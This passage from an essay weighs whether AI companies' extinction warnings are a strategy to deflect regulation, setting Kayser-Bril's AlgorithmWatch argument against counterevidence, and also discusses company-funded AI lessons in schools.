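None of this proves that the lessons are biased. Schools have little money for a new subject, companies know their products well, and the European framework openly discusses bias, energy use and addictive design. But the record of earlier sponsors, such as the coal industry, is a reason to check what a lesson leaves out. An AI company also has a motive that they lacked, because pupils can become its customers. Singer reports that some American schools teach pupils to write instructions for Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. A pupil who learns on one product may keep using it as an adult, even if the lesson was accurate.

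If, as Tully's result suggests, people who understand AI are less inclined to use it for creative work, a company may lose some business by funding good lessons and will probably gain some by funding lessons in using its product. Researchers could test for this by comparing pupils who took company-funded lessons with similar pupils who took independent ones, and asking both groups what can go wrong with AI, who profits from it and which products they use.

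### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think the companies' warnings are a sales strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by demanding more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to harms that have not happened.

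Kayser-Bril's argument depends largely on timing. In early 2023 European politicians were working on a law, the AI Act, that dealt with documented harms such as discrimination and threatened AI companies' profits. That March, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing more powerful models but did not pause themselves. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the statement and praising voluntary rules in the United States, and she later pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings made present harms look small and made it seem that only the makers of AI could control it. He thinks executives probably saw that the story worked, and does not claim that they planned this together.

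Some of the companies' behaviour supports him. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement on extinction, which placed no obligations on the company, but in 2024 the company opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Kayser-Bril writes that official American documents from 2016 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But a White House report from October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a future in which machines escape human control and people are "extinct at worst", although it concluded that such concerns should have little effect on policy at the time. He attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published it, and the signatories included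 many academics with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best known, had just left Google to speak freely. The final AI Act also gave developers of the most capable general-purpose models duties that were not in the Commission's first draft, which would be surprising if the strategy was to avoid regulation.

The idea is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some point. And Hoes and Gilardi found no clear sign that warnings of catastrophe distract ordinary readers from present harms.

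Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. California alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that has publicly described such dangers will find it harder to plead ignorance. The American school programme, which the industry supports, does not mention extinction. If the companies thought talk of extinction sold AI, one might expect them to want it in lessons. Kayser-Bril could answer that the companies have one message for politicians, who write the rules, and another for future customers.

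The companies probably have mixed motives, which may differ between executives. Those motives don't settle whether the danger is real, because someone who profits from a warning may still be right. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests by independent evaluators and the judgement of researchers who do not work for the companies. Pupils can ask PISA's question about who benefits, but they should ask it about reassurances as well as warnings. OpenAI may gain if ministers believe that only a few companies can handle dangerous systems, and also if parents believe that its chatbot is perfectly safe.
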